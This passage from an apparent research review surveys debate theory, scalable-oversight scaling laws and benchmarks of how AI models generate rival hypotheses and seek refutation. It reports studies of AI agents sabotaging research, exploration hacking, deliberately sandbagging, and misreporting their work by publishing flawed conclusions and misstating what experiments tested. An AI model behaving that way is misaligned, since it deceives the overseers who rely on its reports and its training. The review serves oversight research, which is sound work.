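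Another of their theorems treats each human judgement as a probability, because people don't always agree. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. If it excludes a study as flawed, it must also predict what share of people would agree, say three quarters. Its opponent can challenge that figure, and human raters then settle it. The honest side wins the debate with a probability of at least 3/5. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98%. The work required grows with the square of K, which measures how far small errors about individual judgements can shift the final answer.

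The honest debater's workload therefore depends on the argument's length and sensitivity to error, and does not increase with the opponent's ability. If the same were true of rival generators, a laboratory would only need to ask whether the generator was capable enough for the subject, however capable the designer was. But the result depends on strong assumptions: a person with enough time must be able to check the whole argument, and the debaters must predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

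Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work, so other versions of debate let the debaters break a claim into parts and examine only one. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into parts that are too hard to answer. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime, when the number is really the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows the honest debater that the number isn't prime, so at least one of those claims must be false. But to find out which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

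This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by giving the two sides different jobs. The *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* only has to assign each a probability. The prover then gets a reward for picking a subclaim whose probability is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't reliably find a large error in those estimates, so it gains very little by obfuscating.

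The estimator can compete with the prover, on average, using computing effort that the paper calls comparable to the prover's. However, the bound on that effort contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The estimator in the proof also uses the prover's own strategy, so it has all of the prover's ability plus extra computing. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a laboratory could save money by using a weaker generator.

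An honest prover can count on winning only if it also knows the right answer to every subclaim it might face and its conclusion is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change it only slightly. If two thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most studies do so is fairly stable, because it would survive serious flaws in up to a sixth of all the studies. Without stability, an honest prover may lose, but the protection against a dishonest one remains. The original preprint defined stability wrongly, which left an error in its main theorem. Three additional authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

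### What training would have to achieve

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but training still has to find them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained this way. Its example is a hypothetical AI agent, similar to an experiment designer, that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by producing false results.

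Training must reach an approximate *global equilibrium*, where neither debater could do much better by changing its whole strategy. A developer can see that scores have stopped improving, but this may be because the two models have settled into mediocre play or are *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. A generator that withheld its best rival hypotheses in the same way would also be exploration hacking.

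Buhl and colleagues therefore require *exploration guarantees*, evidence that the models aren't forgoing much reward in this way, but they say nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. A laboratory could easily adapt one of their suggestions by freezing the designer and continuing to train the generator. If the designer's score then dropped sharply, the generator's earlier rivals weren't the best it could learn to produce. If the score held steady, the result would be harder to interpret, because the generator might have reached its limit.

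Their sketch allows the estimator a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover, so the critic here may also need more computing power than the system it criticizes. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis.

### Finding a flaw and thinking of a rival

A debater responds to a claim that someone has already stated. If a long argument contains a false step, a debater with enough time can find it by checking each step. In the bacterial example, a critic might find no false step. The enzyme hypothesis predicts that the bacteria will die in experiment 1, they do die, and everything in the designer's account of the experiment may be true. But the account leaves out iron, so a critic would have to think of iron independently.

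Checking a stated claim may not even require an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies methods that use a single prover. A laboratory does need a rival generator, because the generator has to propose a rival hypothesis.

The search for rivals could become a debate in which the designer claims that no strong rival exists. The designer might split this into smaller claims, such as that no rival involves nutrients and that none involves the cell membrane. This closely resembles the argument about the prime number, with families of mechanisms in place of ranges of factors. Like a factor, a rival is hard to find and much easier to check once someone has named it. But a quick test can prove that a number has factors, and no such test exists for unlisted rivals. A human judge couldn't settle even the smallest claims, because nobody can tell by reading whether an unknown explanation involving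 nutrients exists.

A generator that can't identify a specific rival may still be useful as an estimator, because it could give the probability that one exists in each family. A high probability for the nutrient family would warn readers and give the designer a reason to try adding nutrients. The theorem wouldn't guarantee that these probabilities were accurate, so the laboratory would have to check them against cases where the answer was known.

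### Ratings and the size of the gap

The theorems say what an ideal critic could do. To describe how quickly a real one loses ground, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrow the Elo rating system from chess. If one side's rating is higher than the other's by some gap, then

chance that the lower-rated side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With no gap, each side has a 50% chance. The weaker side's chance falls to 24% with a gap of 200 points and to 9% with a gap of 400.

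These are ratings for one particular task, and general ability may translate into them well or badly. Engels and colleagues propose a relation with three parts. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model is hopeless at the task and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, the task rating rises in a straight line:

task rating = rating on the lower plateau + α × (general rating − g₁)

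Above g₂ the model plays as well as anyone can, and the rating is flat again. The weaker model's chance of winning depends heavily on the slope α. Suppose both models are on the rising part of the same line and 400 points apart in general ability. If α is 0.5, the gap on the task is 200 points and the weaker model wins 24% of the time. If α is 2, the gap is 800 points and it wins 1% of the time.

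Engels and colleagues checked this shape with a counting game. Two players take turns counting upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because the opponent must stop somewhere from 17 to 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1. Language models wrote programs that played the game against one another. The results, plotted against the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, showed the expected plateau, rise and second plateau, with some stray points among the weaker models. The upper plateau makes sense because a program that always aims for 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't play any better.

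A very weak generator would offer "no effect" as the rival to every hypothesis. A capable enough generator would find every strong rival in its field, so even a far more capable designer would gain nothing from its advantage. Matching the designer's capability matters between these extremes, and the subject determines where that range begins and ends.

The percentages don't carry over, though, because Elo ratings are for predicting who will win a contest, whereas d is the chance of thinking of something. If nobody mentions iron, the generator has missed it without losing a contest to the designer.

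Engels and colleagues also applied their model to debate, where the gap was between the judge and the debaters. On questions designed to tempt models into repeating common falsehoods, more capable judges earned higher ratings, but more capable debaters did not. Two other sets of questions gave a similar pattern, and on a fourth both ratings stayed mostly flat. They used the fitted lines to predict how well debate would work in a chain where each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the predicted success rate was 51.7% with the best number of links. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so this result is weaker than a comparison with 9% suggests.

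### Debates between equals before a weaker judge

The earlier debate experiments were mostly about weak judges too. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. The debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so the gap was again between judge and debaters.

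Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges, most of them weaker than the debaters, on nine sets of questions. Judges did better after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. They also did better after a debate than when answering alone if the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. Otherwise, debate helped a little or not at all compared with answering alone. Stronger debaters made judges modestly more accurate.

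In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the debaters and the judge again differed in access. The debaters could read a short story, while the judge saw only the quotations they chose. Training a small model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. That figure comes from debates between identical copies of the model, although the trained versions also played a tournament against one another in which the opponents were unequal.

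In Arnesen and colleagues' study, reading a one-sided case for each answer, with no rebuttals, gave the judge most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy. So most of the benefit came from having a case for the other answer. That is encouraging for rival generation, which also presents someone with a neglected alternative. But the question writers had supplied the wrong answers, and Arnesen and colleagues used the one that annotators had marked as the most tempting. The judge therefore had a strong rival to consider without the debaters having to generate it.

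The most recent evidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were equally capable, and the capability gap was between them and the judges. The study recruited 507 people across its experiments and also tested AI judges. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after reading a debate. The AI judges in the table were not told what to believe beforehand.

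| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved after a debate but not after consultancy. Gemma, a very small model, ended up slightly worse than chance. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. The human judges don't fit this suggestion well, because they gained the most even though they were presumably furthest from the debaters in ability. They also started below 50%, partly because the study recruited about equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about each topic, so they had more room to improve than most of the models.

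Carro and colleagues also describe 2026 work by Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that a rival generator's ability matters when it lets the generator contribute something the rest of the system lacks.

The main accuracy figures from Kenton, Arnesen and Carro come from debates between equally capable opponents, so they don't measure how a weaker critic performs. Unequal opponents have been studied in red-teaming, where one model tries to make another misbehave. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found that success falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A generator's performance might decline more gently, because it doesn't have to break through the designer's defences, but the finding is still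 a reason to doubt that last year's model can effectively question this year's.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Even a generator of equal ability adds little if it fails where the designer fails. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

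Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The two strongest models may therefore be a worse pair than their scores suggest, which is a problem for anyone relying on the two models being equally capable. Some of the overlap may come from faulty or misleading questions that any good model would get wrong. Both studies also measured answers to questions, and models might differ more when they have to come up with their own explanations.

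Discussion can fail to correct a group's errors when its members share them, as Carro and colleagues found with AI judges. They put the judges on panels of three or seven, gave some of them false beliefs about the topic, and let them discuss each debate. When every judge was Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges who were right changed their minds more often than outvoted judges who were wrong (25.8% versus 17.7% on panels of three). On panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed (18.7% versus 25.8%). Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while identical panels of seven lost about three points, which could be chance. Adding more copies of the same judge didn't reliably help. The judges on mixed panels also had different personalities, so the mix of models may not be the only reason those panels did better.

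A simple calculation shows how a weaker model can be the better partner. Suppose a copy of the designer, asked for rivals to a hypothesis, misses 20% of strong ones. The laboratory adds the list from a second model. If the two models miss shares m₁ and m₂ of strong rivals, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

The correlations in the table are invented for illustration.

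| Second model | Misses on its own | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the designer | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Equally able, similar training | 20% | 0.8 | 17% |
| Much weaker, different training | 80% | 0.2 | 19% |
| Weaker, different training | 40% | 0.2 | 12% |
| Equally able, different training | 20% | 0.2 | 7% |

The moderately weaker model misses 40% of rivals, twice as many as the copy, yet adding it cuts the joint failures from 20% to 12%. The laboratory gets this benefit only if it uses both lists, since the weaker model's list alone would be worse than the copy's. A different model also helps little if it is too weak, and adding the one that misses 80% on its own barely reduces the joint failures.

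A laboratory could estimate r by giving both models the same planted rivals and counting how many both miss. Leaderboard scores can't provide this estimate. If the designer's copy missed ten out of fifty, the second model's record on those ten would matter more than its overall score. However, ten rivals would give only a rough estimate. A model that found seven of them might have a true success rate on such rivals of anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

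## How well current models propose rivals and seek refutation

Until a laboratory has tried planted rivals on its own generator, it has to rely on other people's measurements. Most of these are of related skills, such as testing one's own guess or explaining a set of data.

### Testing one's own guess

In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. He asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers, and an experimenter answered yes or no to each. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and get a yes, then 20, 22, 24 and get another. Both rules predict a yes each time, so these tests have a discrimination score of zero. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because the suspected rule predicts a no and the answer would be yes.

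Wason compared the number of tests that didn't fit a person's current guess (*incompatible* tests, like 1, 2, 3) with the number that did (*compatible* tests). The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests averaged 1.79 among the six people whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 among the rest.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a version of this task. Three of them ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before answering, making eleven systems in all. Each game started with three numbers that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. The model then alternated between stating a guess and proposing a test, for up to 45 rounds. With ordinary instructions, every system ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones.

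They also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One is an instruction to pick a property of the last test and build a new test with the opposite property. The other is an instruction to keep track of two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. These prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, counting only the six systems with a reasoning mode. The table shows averages calculated from each system's results.

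| Systems | Instructions | Hidden rule found | Incompatible tests per compatible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 |
| Six with reasoning | Consider opposites | 55% | 0.46 |
| Six with reasoning | Track two rules | 57% | 0.65 |
| Five without reasoning | Ordinary | 19% | 0.44 |
| Five without reasoning | Consider opposites | 25% | 0.50 |
| Five without reasoning | Track two rules | 13% | 0.46 |

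Within each group, systems that ran more incompatible tests tended to find the rule more often, but the pattern reverses between the groups. For example, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14 but raised its success from 33% to 41%. Looking for refutations evidently helps, but a model also has to think of the right rule, and reasoning seems to help with that.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of good testing. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, a compatible test can refute the guess. For example, if the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and the guess is "any increasing numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but say that their hidden rules are generally broad. A laboratory that rewarded its designer for incompatible tests would still reward the wrong thing in many real problems.

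The opposites prompt gave similar results on a task from developmental psychology, in which the model must work out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. Average success rose from 52% to 62% in systems with reasoning and stayed at about 44% in those without. The best system on the number task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the rule in 73% of games unaided and 78% with either prompt. It is a 2025 model, so newer ones may gain less from these prompts.

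### Breaking a wrong answer

The REFUTE benchmark, from *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model can refute somebody else's claim. It contains 324 wrong solutions to programming contest problems. For each one, the model had to supply an input on which the program would fail, and a computer checked the input by running the program alongside a correct one. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on fewer than 9% of the wrong programs, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve nearly half of the problems itself. These scores date from February 2025, and developers have since replaced the tested models several times, so the scores don't show how well current models perform.

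Even at the time, the gap was less striking than it looks. Sinha and colleagues estimated the solving rate from ratings rather than measuring it on these problems. They also favoured wrong programs that had passed many of the contest's own tests, and removed any that another model could break with random inputs written without seeing the program. The faults in the remaining programs could therefore be very hard to find, even when the problem was fairly easy to solve.

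In one variation, Sinha and colleagues gave the models a correct program as well as the wrong one. The correct program is in effect a strong rival hypothesis, since the two programs agree on most inputs and the model has to find one on which they differ. With this help, o3-mini broke 9.3% of the wrong programs, compared with 8.6% without it, a difference of about two problems. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with the help (4.6%) than without it (5.8%). These models struggled to find an experiment that would separate two explanations even when given both.

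### Hypotheses that scientists rated

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study of scientific ideas, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They gave 26 models the puzzle and background from recent preprints and had them propose hypotheses. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate the proposals, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

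Bao and colleagues state in their abstract that no model spontaneously proposes a null hypothesis, a claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference. Their results support only the weaker claim that every model, including systems that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses less often than scientists, who did so infrequently themselves. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this from the scientific literature, because researchers seldom publish negative findings.

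This finding is compatible with a weak generator offering "no effect" as the rival to everything, because the tasks differ. The models in this study were answering a puzzle, which usually presupposes that there is something to explain. A generator has to challenge a stated hypothesis, and denying the effect is the obvious way to do that. Still, a laboratory shouldn't count on a model to propose the null hypothesis unprompted. In a trial of a cold remedy, for example, omitting it would leave out a strong rival. Adding it to every list by hand would take almost no effort.

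Bao and colleagues also compared the hypotheses with one another. Models without a reasoning mode produced similar hypotheses, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. The study found no evidence that models from the same company produced more similar hypotheses. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that models from the same company share more wrong answers on test questions. If the result for hypotheses holds up, using a different company's model to generate rivals may not be enough to keep both models from missing the same hypotheses.

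Grading a generator by scientists' ratings is risky because scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and rated those ideas as more probable though less novel. A generator graded this way might learn to propose minor variations on the laboratory's hypothesis. Bao and colleagues prompted three existing AI judges to use the scientists' scale, but none reached a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. A small model trained on the ratings did better. Given two biology hypotheses, it picked the one a scientist thought more likely to be true in 67% of cases. The ratings record only what scientists believed, and nobody ran experiments to find out which hypotheses were right.

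### Recovering a mechanism from data

If the hypothesis under test is wrong, the most valuable rival is the true mechanism. MechHypoBench, a benchmark released in October 2026, measures how well AI agents can work out a true mechanism from data. To build it, Xie, Long and colleagues (*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, 2026) expressed mechanisms from published papers as equations, then used the equations to generate responses for the conditions recorded in unrelated scientific datasets. This gave them data with the uneven coverage of real measurements, but they knew exactly what mechanism had produced the responses. They also disguised the labels so that an agent couldn't just remember the original paper.

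The agent analyses part of the data and explains in ordinary English how the responses arise. A separate model, the interpreter, reads only that explanation. For each of a set of comparisons that the agent never saw, it gives the probability that the response will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. Xie and colleagues score the result in two ways:

- Agreement is the share of comparisons in which the direction that the interpreter thinks likeliest is correct.
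- The penalty is the average of −log(probability given to the correct direction), so a lower figure is better.

The penalty is large for confident mistakes. With natural logarithms, it is 0.11 for giving the correct direction a probability of 0.9, 1.10 for one third, and 4.6 for 0.01.

The table shows agreement on 120 easy and 180 hard tasks. The reference answers describe the true mechanism, so they show how well the interpreter can do when the explanation is right.

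| What the interpreter read | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Reference answer in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Explanation by AI-Scientist-v2, using GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Explanation by Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% |

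GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better with a library of written scientific guidance, scoring 64.9% on easy tasks and 50.8% on hard ones. Those scores were still 22.7 and 32.1 points below the reference answer given in words. AI-Scientist-v2, a system designed for research, did worse than a general coding agent running the same model.

Claude Sonnet 5 appears to do worse on hard tasks than a mismatched mechanism, one unrelated to the data. This is partly because Xie and colleagues scored a missing answer as if the agent had written nothing, and the general agents failed to return a valid answer on 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, depending on the configuration. The scores therefore mix the quality of an agent's ideas with its ability to finish the task. Claude Sonnet 5 does better on the penalty, at 1.88 against 3.15, because the mismatched mechanism led the interpreter into confident mistakes.

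Part of the difficulty is noticing what needs explaining. When Xie and colleagues gave agents a summary of how responses varied across conditions, agreement rose by 10 points for both agents they tested. Telling the agents to keep records of their findings, including what might prove each one wrong, added only about 2 points. A system that generates rival hypotheses might likewise do better with a good summary of the existing data than with an instruction to be critical.

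A generator has an easier job than these agents in one respect, since it can propose several explanations and only one has to be strong, whether or not it is true. The 49.3% agreement score therefore doesn't estimate the detection probability, *d*, but it does suggest that a capable 2026 model often misses the mechanism behind the data when it can give only one answer.

In *Counter-Hypothesis Generation*, Abdolmaleki, Maladry and colleagues (2026) ask models for plausible hypotheses after some of the background facts have changed. They report notable limitations even in advanced reasoning models. The task is further from rival generation than its name suggests, because a rival hypothesis has to explain the same facts. In the bacterial example, the task would be like asking what probably killed the bacteria if someone had also heated the dish.

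### What research agents do with evidence

An agent can propose a good rival and then ignore the result that supports it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures in eight areas of science, using more than 25,000 runs of agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents. The sample was limited, so the agent had to choose tests that would distinguish the remaining candidates.

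An agent's *trace* is the step-by-step record of what it wrote and did. A model labeled each step in a sample of these traces as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. They revised a belief after a refutation in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

The 68% includes any trace in which the agent ignored evidence, even if it used nine results and ignored only one. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent never met a refutation, so it doesn't mean that agents gave up a refuted belief only a quarter of the time. Agents ignored evidence less often in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses (60%) than in those that mostly involved following a procedure (82%), where an unused result may do little harm. But 60% is still high for tasks that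 depend on using the evidence.

More recent models still have this problem. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks drawn mostly from recent papers. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. An AI judge, calibrated against human experts, checked each run's code, data and report for 45 kinds of failure. The table shows four of them.

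| Failure | Share of 800 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its work but reported the conclusion unrevised | 82.5% |
| The agent left contradictory evidence unaddressed | 60.8% |
| The agent presented an experiment as testing a hypothesis that it didn't test | 52.5% |
| The agent set a condition for disproof that was out of reach | 44.6% |

Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the category that contains the 82.5% figure, because annotators found those failures harder to judge. The overall pattern varied little between models. Runs with Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 14 of the 45 failures, the fewest of any combination, compared with 18 for the worst.

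The last two rows of the table are examples of false assurance, because in both the reader sees a test that the hypothesis was never likely to fail. The first row suggests that criticism alone changes little. If an agent can find a serious flaw and publish anyway, it could also read a rival generator's list and ignore it. A reward based on the discrimination score would at least penalize the agent for ignoring a listed rival.

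Fei and colleagues also argue that software could refuse to accept a report until the agent had dealt with the flaws it recorded, but could not detect that the agent never thought of a second hypothesis, because the agent's files would contain nothing to compare with the first. They conclude that this failure depends on the model itself. That is fair for an agent working alone, but a separate generator could add a second hypothesis to the record.

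### Beliefs that were never overturned

The *Hypothesis Evolution Protocol* requires an agent to keep such a record. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) had agents enter each hypothesis in a register with a probability that it was true. An agent could change the probability only by attaching evidence that it had certified as sound. It could declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. The agents used the protocol to study which crystal structures a computer model of atoms favors, and why.

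Takahara and Mizoguchi compared three base models on one task, with three runs each. GPT-5.5 produced an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, GPT-5.4-mini 6.7 and GPT-4.1 4.0. Those counts include hypotheses that agents made by refining or merging earlier ones. Based on the share proposed from scratch, the models produced roughly 3.7, 3.6 and 2.5 new hypotheses per run. So GPT-5.5 came up with about as many new ideas as GPT-5.4-mini, and its advantage was mostly in developing them. With so few runs, these differences are uncertain, and the counts don't show how many of the hypotheses were strong rivals.

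Across three tasks, each apparently run once, no hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that warranted them, or that it may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough to overturn them.

The first reading has some support. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, while those proposed from scratch started at 0.35, so many of the favourites had already been through tests in an earlier form. The second reading is also plausible, because the same agent proposed the hypotheses, chose the tests and judged the evidence. The sample is too small to decide between the two readings. If ten unrelated hypotheses each had a 0.8 chance of being right, all ten would be right about 11% of the time. A better test would be to give the agent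 a convincing but false hypothesis and see whether it ever runs the experiment that would refute it.

### What POPPER guarantees

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system with a mathematical guarantee against accepting false hypotheses. The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. One of the paper's examples is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. The main null hypothesis is that it doesn't.

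One agent proposes a test that has its own smaller null hypothesis, such as "the activity of ZAP70 is unrelated to that of interleukin-2 genes". A second agent analyses existing data and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the smaller null is true. POPPER converts the p-value into an *e-value*:

e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

If κ is 0.5, which fits the figures in the ZAP70 example, e equals 0.5/√p. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate, so a rate of 10% requires a product of 10. In the ZAP70 example, the first test gave a p-value of 1.0, an e-value of 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088, which brought the product to 2.67. The third test produced no result and, judging from the figures, POPPER counted it as another 0.5,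 which halved the product. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047, an e-value of about 23, which raised the product to 30.78.

When the null is true, an e-value averages no more than 1, so the product behaves like the winnings in the fair game behind Ma and colleagues' evidence ratio. The chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten. Huang and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

1. If the main null is true, the smaller null in every test is true as well.
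2. Each e-value averages no more than 1 given the earlier data, which requires choosing a test without looking at the data it will use.
3. The decision to stop depends only on data already seen.

Whether this protects against strong rivals depends on the first condition. Suppose ZAP70 doesn't regulate interleukin-2, and the two are related only because both are active in the same immune cells. The main null is then true, but the smaller null is false, because the two genes' activity rises and falls together across tissues. The first condition fails, so the guarantee doesn't apply. With enough data, POPPER could accept the false hypothesis almost every time.

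The guarantee therefore covers the null and any other rival that predicts no unusual result in any test. In the bacterial example, if the smaller null is that the compound makes no difference to survival, experiment 1 protects against "no effect" but not against iron binding. Experiment 2, with added iron, would protect well against both. But the agent would have to think of iron to know that experiment 1 broke the first condition.

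POPPER includes a *relevance checker*, a model that rates how strongly the main null hypothesis implies the smaller null examined by each proposed test. In a sample of proposed tests, it rated 85% of the smaller nulls as strongly implied, while people using the same scale gave that rating to 77%. To reject the test of gene activity, the checker would have to propose a rival explanation in which ZAP70 doesn't regulate interleukin-2 but their activity still matches.

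The experiments also don't test how often POPPER would accept a hypothesis when a strong rival was true. Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data, which destroys the real relationships between variables, including those that a strong rival would produce. POPPER accepted between 8% and 10% of these false hypotheses, close to its limit of 10%. This result supports its use against chance findings.

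### Whether proposing rivals lags behind designing experiments

The evidence doesn't establish that models design experiments better than they think of rivals, though this would be natural to suspect because a model can calculate a score for a design but has to come up with a rival itself. REFUTE provides evidence against it for the models of early 2025, which rarely found a separating test even when they were given the strong rival. MechHypoBench shows that newer models often miss the true mechanism, but its agents analysed fixed data and never chose an experiment. Wason's task requires both skills, so a model's success rate can't show which one caused its failures. None of these studies measures the two skills separately in one model on the same problems.

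The missing measurement would use problems for which investigators already know a strong rival and an experiment that exposes it. They would give the same model each problem in three versions, starting afresh each time:

- With the hypothesis and the data, the model has to propose rivals. The share of problems in which it finds the planted one estimates *d*.
- With the planted rival added, the model has to choose an experiment. Investigators can compare its discrimination score with the best score available.
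- With only the hypothesis and the data again, the model has to do the whole job and choose an experiment that would expose the planted rival.

HypoSpace, a 2026 benchmark, asks models for a whole set of acceptable hypotheses, so it may provide part of the first measurement. Xie and colleagues list it among the benchmarks with artificial data and countable hypotheses.

Suppose a model finds the planted rival in 40% of problems and, when given the rival, chooses a good experiment in 90%. If the two skills are independent, it should do both in about 36% of problems. Perfecting its choice of experiments would raise that only to 40%, while doubling its success at finding rivals would raise it to 72%. If the two figures were reversed, as REFUTE suggests they might have been in early 2025, perfecting its search for rivals would add only four points, and the laboratory would do better to spend its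 money on improving experiment design.

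## Drawing out the generator's full ability

A laboratory whose generator finds too few strong rival hypotheses may be able to improve the results without a better model. It can reword the request, ask more often, add tools or a second model, or train the generator further. A new prompt takes minutes and a training run may take weeks, so it makes sense to start with the quicker methods.

### Better prompts

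A request for "an alternative explanation" leaves out most of what the generator needs. A better request would include the data, the hypothesis and the proposed experiment, and ask what else could produce the same result in that experiment. In the bacteria example, the laboratory might ask how the compound could kill the bacteria without touching the enzyme. No study described here has compared these ways of asking for rival hypotheses, though prompts borrowed from psychology did help reasoning models on Wason's number task.

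A prompt that helps one model can hurt another. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to answer test questions wrongly, then tried to recover their real performance. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. A generator isn't normally told to fail, so these figures don't show how much worked examples would change its performance. Still, a laboratory should retest its prompt whenever it changes models.

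### More samples

Asking the same question many times is nearly as easy. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works on puzzles for which every solution could be listed. In the hardest kind, models saw examples of how two parents' traits determine a trait in their offspring, and had to propose logical rules that fitted them. Each model had as many attempts as there were rules to find. GPT-5 found 48% of the rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47% and GPT-4o 14%. Newer models may do better.

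This share, called *recovery*, is the nearest thing to a measured detection probability, but it differs from d, which is the probability that the generator proposes at least one strong rival. If a hypothesis had three strong rivals and the generator found each independently with probability 0.48, it would find at least one 86% of the time. Real misses probably aren't independent, though, and the designer's score depends specifically on the closest rival.

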